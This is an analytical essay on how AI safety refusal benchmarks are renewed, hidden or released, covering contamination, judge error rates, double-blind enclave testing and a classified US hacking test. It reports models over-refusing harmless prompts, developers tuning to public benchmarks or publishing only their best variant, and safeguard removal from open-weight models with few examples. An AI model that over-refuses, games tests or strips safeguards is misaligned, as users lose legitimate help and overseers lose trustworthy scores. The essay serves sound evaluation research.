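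A renewed test is useful for tracking progress only if it ranks models in much the same order as the old one. When the team rebuilt its test without any of the earlier prompts, the rank correlation with the original was 0.82, where 1 means an identical order. This means that four of the 45 possible pairs among the ten models changed places. Across five changes to the set-up, the average correlation was 0.89. The original test couldn't clearly separate 13 of the pairs, so most of the swaps may have been between nearly equal models.

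*SSP-Bench* found a rank correlation of about 0.73 between fixed refusal tests and a benchmark that generates new items. Renewed tests can therefore show which models are clearly stronger or weaker, but a change of one or two places in the ranking after the items are renewed means little.

Jailbreak Distillation changes the attack prompts but keeps the same 200 underlying requests, so a developer who has trained a model to refuse those requests in any wording could still have an unfair advantage. Every public renewal also releases hundreds of working jailbreak prompts. Zhang and colleagues consider the risk small because they use attacks that are already public, but they choose the prompts that work on the most models, which makes the collection more useful to an attacker than a random sample.

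ClearHarm instead uses a small set of carefully chosen requests. It excludes matters on which developers can reasonably disagree, such as violent fiction and extreme political opinions, and includes only requests about weapons and malicious code that a model should decline in any context. Each category has the same mix of sentence structures, so differences between categories are less likely to come from grammar.

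ClearHarm's 179 requests can measure a model's overall refusal rate to within about 4 percentage points if the true rate is near 90%. If the requests are spread evenly over the five categories, the margin within each is about 10 points, which is too wide for fine comparisons. The test's small size doesn't protect it from contamination, because a developer can teach a model to refuse with few examples. Clear requests make ClearHarm a better test, but keeping its scores meaningful would require new or hidden items.

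### Hidden items and the case for training on public ones

Contamination is a good reason to withhold some test requests, even if no one ever uses the public ones to remove a model's safeguards. Without hidden requests, an outsider who sees a refusal rate of 97% can't easily tell whether the model would refuse 97% or 88% of similar requests. A few hundred hidden requests are enough to detect a gap that large.

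Testing a hosted model can expose hidden test items, because the requests go to its developer's servers. The GSM1k team thought developers were unlikely to train on these items, but kept a small reserve of unused problems in case they did. The team also promised to publish everything by June 2025, or sooner if three unrelated open-weight models reached 95% accuracy. Such a commitment eventually lets others check the test's quality.

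The main objection to treating contamination as damage is that training on public harmful requests may make models safer. Irpan and colleagues found that their HarmBench-based training made Gemini 2.5 Flash less susceptible to jailbreaks. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, training on the collection that overlapped with BeaverTails also helped protect refusals on AdvBench, which shared almost no requests with that collection, so the models must have learned more than a list of requests to refuse.

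Suppose a model declines 80% of both public and hidden requests before it is trained on the public ones, and afterwards declines 97% of the public requests and 88% of the hidden ones. Its public score rises by 17 points, of which 8 carry over to the hidden set and are real progress. Forbidding developers to train on public requests would make the public score more accurate but lose those 8 points of safety. Small developers would probably lose the most, because large companies can write their own training material.

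Public benchmarks can also encourage safety training that is too narrow. Golchin and Wetter suspect that developers' safety training relies on the same alarming words as the public benchmarks, since their rewording worked on every model they tried. If they are right, more training on requests in the same style would keep raising public benchmark scores while leaving models largely unprotected against indirect requests.

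This objection supports publishing many requests for training, but not the ones used for official scores. The industry consortium MLCommons already divides its AILuminate safety test into public and hidden parts. Holding back a random half of one list would mainly reveal whether a model had memorised the other half, because both halves would share the same style. A benchmark's makers should therefore write some of the hidden requests in a different style, to test whether the model still recognises harm in unfamiliar wording.

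## Release policies for safety test sets compared

Test makers disagree about how much of a safety test to hide and from whom. JailbreakBench and HarmBench are public, while other tests require people to apply for access. Young and Moody (2026) plan to give approved researchers the 1,554 requests for harmful software in *A Validated Prompt Bank for Malicious Code Generation*, which come from four existing benchmarks. *KZ-SafetyPrompts* (Zaghouani, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) has a similar policy for its 5,717 prompts in Kazakh, written as a child or teenager might write them.

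Some tests are partly open. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger et al., 2025) introduced MLCommons' AILuminate, which tests how chatbots handle 12 kinds of hazard, from violent crime to unreliable health advice. *FORTRESS* (Knight, Deshpande et al., 2025) released one part of a test from the data company Scale AI and withheld another. The test covers weapons, political violence and other serious crime. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek et al., 2026) publishes FAR.AI's scores for how well leading hosted models resist jailbreaks, but not the details of the attacks. The White House set the most secretive policy in *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order of 2 June 2026 that told US agencies to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities.

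| Test | Open to anyone | Restricted, and who can get it | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| JailbreakBench | Requests, working attacks, judge, scores | Nothing | Most attack code was already public, and defenders can train on the attacks |
| HarmBench | Requests, attack methods, judge | Nothing | Results that researchers can compare |
| Malicious-code prompt bank | Labels and code | Prompt text, for approved researchers | Possible misuse |
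| KZ-SafetyPrompts | A paper with 11 sample prompts | Full set, for non-commercial researchers who apply | Sensitive subjects, especially child exploitation and self-harm |
| AILuminate | 1,200 demonstration prompts | The rest of 12,000 practice prompts, on request; 12,000 official prompts, for no developer | Practice prompts help developers improve; hidden ones stop them training on the test |
| FORTRESS | 500 attack prompts, 500 harmless counterparts, 500 scoring guides | A private set, for later release | Contamination |
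| FAR.AI leaderboard | Scores, methods, redacted report | Full report, for governments, safety institutes, leading developers and established security researchers | Operational details could enable misuse |
| US cyber tests | The executive order | Tests and thresholds; agencies share assessments "as appropriate" | The order gives none for the secrecy |

AILuminate is less open than MLCommons's description suggests. MLCommons calls the practice set public on its methodology page, but offers only a tenth of it for open download in its release announcement.

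### What the policies withhold from people removing safeguards

Restricting access to plain requests does little to keep training material from anyone, because earlier experiments removed safeguards with between ten and 100 harmful examples. All the prompts in the malicious-code bank, for example, come from benchmarks that were already public, and two of the four sources carry a licence that lets anyone redistribute them. Young and Moody also release their labels openly and note that researchers could use these to rebuild a related set of prompts from AdvBench. The application process withholds almost nothing that wasn't already public, though it may discourage casual misuse and leave a record of who asked for access.

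KZ-SafetyPrompts contains new material, but its prompts average six words and include no instructions, so a Kazakh speaker could write ten similar ones in a few minutes. Zaghouani and colleagues restrict access mainly because of the subject matter, which is a sensible reason for care with prompts about child exploitation, whether or not anyone would use them to alter a model.

The most sensitive training material in the comparison, the grading questions in FORTRESS, is openly available. For each attack prompt, experts wrote four to seven yes-or-no questions that the judge uses to check for a harmful answer. The questions use only unclassified information and don't supply the answer, but they outline what a useful harmful answer would contain. A non-expert would find that outline much harder to write than a harmful request.

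The same questions make FORTRESS the most useful of these sets for checking a model after safety removal, because they let a judge tell whether the model gives real help or merely agrees to. Knight and colleagues had good reasons to publish them, since developers need to make the same distinction and the paired harmless prompts expose models that refuse too much. In their tests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored only 14 out of 100 for risk but had the highest score for refusing harmless prompts, at 22, while DeepSeek-R1 scored 78 for risk and almost zero for unnecessary refusals. Publishing the prompts and scores but giving the questions only to vetted testers would keep much of this benefit.

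Hiding AILuminate's official prompts barely affects this use. If a model stripped of its safeguards truly complies with 90% of requests, the 1,200 open prompts are enough to estimate that rate to within about 1.7 percentage points. The 12,000 hidden prompts would narrow the margin to about 0.5 points, which is more precision than anyone removing safeguards is likely to need.

Limiting access to a test set makes it harder to use for advertising a model stripped of its safety training, but doesn't reliably prevent this. Anyone can run a public test on a stripped model and quote the result. Young and Moody restrict their set and forbid people to train models to produce more malicious code, but they allow them to measure refusal, so an approved user could still score a stripped model and publish the figure. MLCommons runs AILuminate's official test itself and could decline to grade such a model.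 Its headline results are also grades from Poor to Excellent, and a grade of "Poor" would advertise a stripped model less effectively than a refusal rate of 2.2%.

FAR.AI's leaderboard offers the least help with safeguard removal, because it covers hosted models and its public report leaves out details of the successful jailbreaks. Attackers can learn from the scores which companies' models are the weakest, but not how to get past their safeguards. FAR.AI sent the full report to leading developers before publication so they could correct errors and improve their defences. Others can apply for it by giving their name, organisation and intended use. The disclosure section sets no deadline for fixes and doesn't define an "established" security researcher, so a capable newcomer can't know in advance whether they qualify.

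### What outsiders can find in a public test

Public tests let outsiders find mistakes. That is how researchers discovered that AdvBench contains near-duplicates, that HarmBench's judge is inconsistent, and that earlier judges scored useless answers too highly.

Another problem is that a single refusal rate combines requests for working software with requests to explain a technique. Young and Moody found this by comparing public benchmarks about malicious code. Five language models from different companies classified 3,133 requests by majority vote. They labelled 130 of AdvBench's 520 requests as asking for software, compared with 695 of 1,820 in CySecBench and all 473 in RMCBench.

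Because of this mixture, the same model can have very different refusal rates on different benchmarks. A model that declined every request for software but only half of the requests for information would refuse 62.5% of AdvBench, 69% of the CySecBench requests and 100% of RMCBench. A company could truthfully quote any of these figures, and a reader would need to see the requests to understand why they differ.

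The classification also shows why one automatic judge may not be enough. Google's Gemini 3 Flash labelled 1,317 requests as asking for software, while Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder-Next labelled 1,853. Gemini gave no usable label for 430 requests, but even if it had counted all of them as asking for software, its total would still have been 106 lower than Qwen's. Agreement among the five models was high (0.876 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), but that figure covers only the 2,488 requests that all five labelled, and no person checked whether the shared answers were right.

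Restricted access to KZ-SafetyPrompts makes a possible flaw hard to assess. Zaghouani and colleagues report that OpenAI's GPT-4o refused only 28.2% of a sample of 1,001 prompts, and interpret this as evidence of safety gaps in Kazakh. But all 11 sample prompts in their paper are questions that a good assistant should answer, such as whether constant shouting at home is normal. Their keyword-based judge also counts a safety warning or a referral to a support service as a refusal. It could therefore count a caring answer to a distressed child as a refusal and a useful answer about exam nerves as a failure to refuse.

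The researchers acknowledge that many prompts in some categories ask for help, and that their judge can't distinguish harmful answers from appropriate ones. How much this affects the 28.2% depends on how many of the 5,717 prompts resemble the samples, which only people with access to the full set can check.

A test maker can still publish a judge's error rates without publishing dangerous answers. Timm and colleagues compared FAR.AI's judge, which combines three automatic scores, with human labels for 600 jailbreak attempts. The judge agreed with the labels 89.0% of the time, but it missed 23.6% of real successes and counted 2.3% of failed attempts as successes. These rates imply about 245 successful jailbreaks in the sample, of which the judge missed about 58, and about eight false alarms. The leaderboard therefore probably understates how often jailbreaks work.

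The judge's errors also make comparisons between subjects unreliable. It missed 33% of successful jailbreaks about biology but only 11.4% of those about cyberattacks. Ignoring false alarms, if attacks worked on 60% of requests in both subjects, the measured success rates would be about 40% for biology and 53% for cyberattacks. A reader might conclude that a company has stronger safeguards for biology when the difference comes entirely from the judge's errors.

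The 89% figure may be somewhat high. FAR.AI staff wrote the labels, and they were experts in attacking models rather than in weapons. After the first comparison, the team re-examined only the cases where the person and the judge disagreed, so any cases where both made the same mistake still counted as agreements. An outside reviewer with access to the full set of answers could also check a random sample of the agreements.

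### The case for published tests by specialists

Adam Hadley, the executive director of Tech Against Terrorism, argues that specialists should write and publish safety tests. He points out that anyone can follow models' abilities on public leaderboards, which often update within hours of a release. Developers mostly measure safety in private, against their own standards, and don't have to report the results.

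Hadley expects all leading models eventually to contain enough information to help terrorists. Which requests they refuse will then be what matters, and developers can test and improve refusals between releases. But developers tend to prepare for the questions they expect. In his organisation's pilot, models refused about 80% of requests about explosives but complied with about two thirds of requests on topics such as operational security and planning. Someone who studies terrorist groups is more likely than a software engineer to think of such requests.

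Hadley argues that publication would let people compare models, let critics examine the methods, and give careful developers credit for their work. He has an interest in the proposal because he runs a body that builds such a test, but the argument doesn't depend on who makes it. None of these benefits requires publishing every request. Comparing models and crediting developers require trustworthy scores, while criticising the methods requires a sample of the requests and some evidence about the judge.

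Hadley is also particularly worried about open-weight models whose safeguards have been removed. He wants developers to try removing their own models' safeguards before release and publish the results. They could leave out the method and report how far the refusal rate fell and how useful the altered model remained. The public would learn far more about an open-weight model from these results than from its refusal rate before alteration.

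### What secrecy costs

A company that owns a hidden test may also do business with the developers whose models it grades. Truong and colleagues discuss the case of Scale AI, which runs private leaderboards and supplies training data to developers. Even if nobody leaks a question, the training data could resemble the test and give the company's clients an advantage. Outsiders can't compare the training data with the test if both are private.

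A nonprofit can have a milder form of the same problem. AILuminate's working group was open to anyone, but one of its three chairs worked at Google, and its contributors included employees of Meta and Nvidia. MLCommons would struggle to build a good test without such people's expertise in testing models. But their employers also build models, so an outside check of the official prompts and grades would be valuable.

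Researchers can't repeat a hidden test or investigate an odd result. Owners of different hidden tests may also rank the same models differently, and without the questions, researchers can't tell whether one ranking is wrong or the tests measure different things.

Hiding the questions also doesn't stop a developer from choosing which results people see. Truong and colleagues cite reports that Meta tested 27 versions of Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare anonymous models, and published only the strongest result. The owner of a hidden test could prevent this by limiting submissions or publishing every result.

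Hidden prompts can also leak to the developer of a hosted model during testing. Suppose a tester draws 1,000 prompts at random from a pool of 12,000 each time it tests one company's models. After ten tests, the company has received about 58% of the pool. If the tester never reuses a prompt, the pool runs out after 12 tests.

Scale AI tries to limit this advantage by excluding models that may have been exposed to its prompts. This protects the ranking but makes it harder to track a developer's progress across releases. A tester can also use a contract to forbid a developer from keeping the prompts, but must trust the developer to comply.

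Testers can download open-weight models and run a hidden refusal test on their own computers, so the test can stay hidden much longer if they use it only on these models. However, such testing measures only the safeguards in the model itself, not any filter that a business adds when it offers the model to customers.

### Private content with public design

Truong and colleagues propose keeping a test's content private while publishing its design. They use "content" to mean the questions, the expected answers, the rule for judging a response, and the method for combining results into a score. The design includes what the test is supposed to measure and the evidence that it does so.

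Their model is the SAT, a US university entrance exam. The College Board, which runs it, keeps current questions secret but publishes the specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades. The US standards agency NIST took a similar approach to face recognition. It tested companies' software on images the companies hadn't seen, then published its procedures, error rates and findings on demographic bias. NIST may now be extending this approach to AI. Kelley (2026) reports in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* that the agency will use exclusive data to grade models in selected areas.

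It is harder to show that a refusal test measures what it should than to show this for a College Board exam. The College Board can compare students' scores with their later grades, but nobody can reliably observe whether a model with a high refusal rate helps fewer criminals. The evidence has to come mainly from people who examine the requests, the answers and the judge's decisions. For a hidden test, a few independent reviewers would need confidential access. They could publish the number of near-duplicates, the share of requests with legitimate uses, and the judge's error rate in each category without revealing the requests.

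The proposal is unclear about whether the judge should be public. Truong and colleagues classify the rule for judging answers as private content, but elsewhere they include scoring criteria in the public design. This matters for safeguard removal because a judge that can assess expert answers is much harder to replace than a list of requests. A reasonable compromise would be to publish the general standard for a harmful answer and the judge's error rates, but keep detailed scoring guides for dangerous subjects private. This would be stricter than the policy for FORTRESS, but readers could still see what a score means.

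Private content also needs maintenance, and Truong and colleagues recommend replacing questions regularly. They also consider the opposite policy of publishing everything and continually adding new questions. Its supporters argue that hidden content favours people with privileged access. This is a serious objection for small developers, who may not know anyone at the organisation that runs the test. AILuminate's practice set partly addresses this problem by giving them similar prompts.

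If test makers followed the proposal strictly, people removing safeguards would get no new requests from the test, no detailed judge and no easy way to get a score to advertise. They could still use AdvBench and other sets that are already public. For requests about ordinary crime, the main benefit would therefore be more trustworthy scores for honest developers. The policy would do more to limit safeguard removal if the test included expert material that isn't yet public.

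### Testing a model when neither side can see the other's material

Google DeepMind has tried to prevent hidden prompts from leaking to the developer. In *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) announced an August pilot using a Gemini Flash Lite model and confidential benchmarks. The company's partners are the Singapore AI Safety Institute, MLCommons, OpenMined and AVERI. Previously, either the evaluator had to reveal its prompts to the developer or the developer had to hand over its model's weights. In the pilot, Google can't see the prompts and the evaluator can't see the weights.

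The pilot uses a secure enclave, an isolated part of a computer system designed so that even its operator can't read what is being processed. In a typical arrangement of this kind, the test works as follows:

1. The developer and the evaluator agree on a program that will run the test and decide what it may report.
2. The hardware produces a signed statement identifying the program inside the enclave, and both sides check it.
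3. The developer sends the encrypted weights and the evaluator sends the encrypted prompts, each with a key that only the approved program can use.
4. The model answers the prompts inside the enclave, and only the agreed results come out.

The enclave gives the evaluator evidence that the developer couldn't read the prompts, rather than just a promise not to store them. But the evaluator still has to trust the chip makers and Google, which both owns the model and provides the cloud service that hosts the enclave. Someone also has to inspect the program carefully, because it could expose the prompts by copying them into an ordinary log. Hosting the enclave on another company's cloud would at least separate the model's owner from the operator of the computers.

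The enclave can't show whether the test is any good, because neither Google nor outsiders can see the requests and challenge badly written ones. The evaluator also needs to read enough of the model's answers to check the judge, so the agreed results have to include more than a single score. Independent reviewers could examine the prompts before they enter the enclave, which would combine this method with the proposal to keep the content private and the design public.

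Keeping the test secret while it runs doesn't prove that customers use the model that was tested. The signed statement can identify the program and perhaps the exact file of weights, but a hosted service also has filters and standing instructions that affect what it refuses. The public would need evidence that the test included these and that the developer hadn't changed them afterwards. The developer and evaluator should also agree in advance to publish the result, or a poor score might never appear.

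The method does little to directly stop people from removing safeguards. It keeps prompts from the company that owns a hosted model, but people who remove safeguards from open-weight models get their prompts elsewhere. It is most useful for tests that contain unusually dangerous material, because a government body could run them on a hosted model without giving the developer a copy that someone might later steal.

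### Classified tests of hacking ability

The US executive order of June 2026 keeps both the test and its threshold secret. It requires the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency to develop "a classified benchmarking process" for advanced cyber capabilities. The process also sets the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA director decides whether a model has reached that threshold after consulting other officials.

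Participation is voluntary. Developers can ask whether a model in development meets the definition, and can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order says agencies will share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but it doesn't require a public report.

The government has since revealed little about the system. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that officials had finished the voluntary framework but wouldn't publish it, although it isn't classified. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. Later that month, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* that the NSA's deputy director did not say which companies were taking part. The public therefore can't tell which models the agency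 has tested or how they performed.

Secrecy is easier to justify for government capability tests than for ordinary refusal benchmarks. A government hacking test might draw on unfixed weaknesses in real systems. A secret threshold also makes it harder for a developer to keep a model's measured abilities just below the limit. Hidden scoring can work as economists expect in this case because the developer depends on the government's verdict.

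Secrecy has less to do with safeguard removal because the order concerns what a model can do, and a list of hacking tasks wouldn't directly show anyone how to stop a model from refusing. But published tasks could serve as training material for attack skills, and a high score on them could help someone advertise a model with its safeguards removed to criminals. Keeping the tasks classified prevents both uses. The model's overall result would reveal far less than the tasks, so the same argument doesn't justify hiding the result.

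The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the order for letting the NSA both set the standard and decide which models meet it. With no outside check, technical mistakes could go unnoticed. The paper proposes that federally funded research centres, which already have secure facilities and suitable experts, assess the evaluation standards while government agencies keep the final decision. These centres don't rely on AI developers for money, but they do depend on government agencies for work and funding, so they would be better placed to catch technical errors than to resist political pressure from those agencies.

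The secrecy matters most when a developer plans to release a model's weights. Officials might find that the model is unusually good at hacking, but the order expressly rules out using this process to require a license or permission. The developer could therefore still release the weights, and people deciding whether to host or use the model might never learn of the finding. Publishing only whether the model crossed the threshold would warn them without revealing the tasks.
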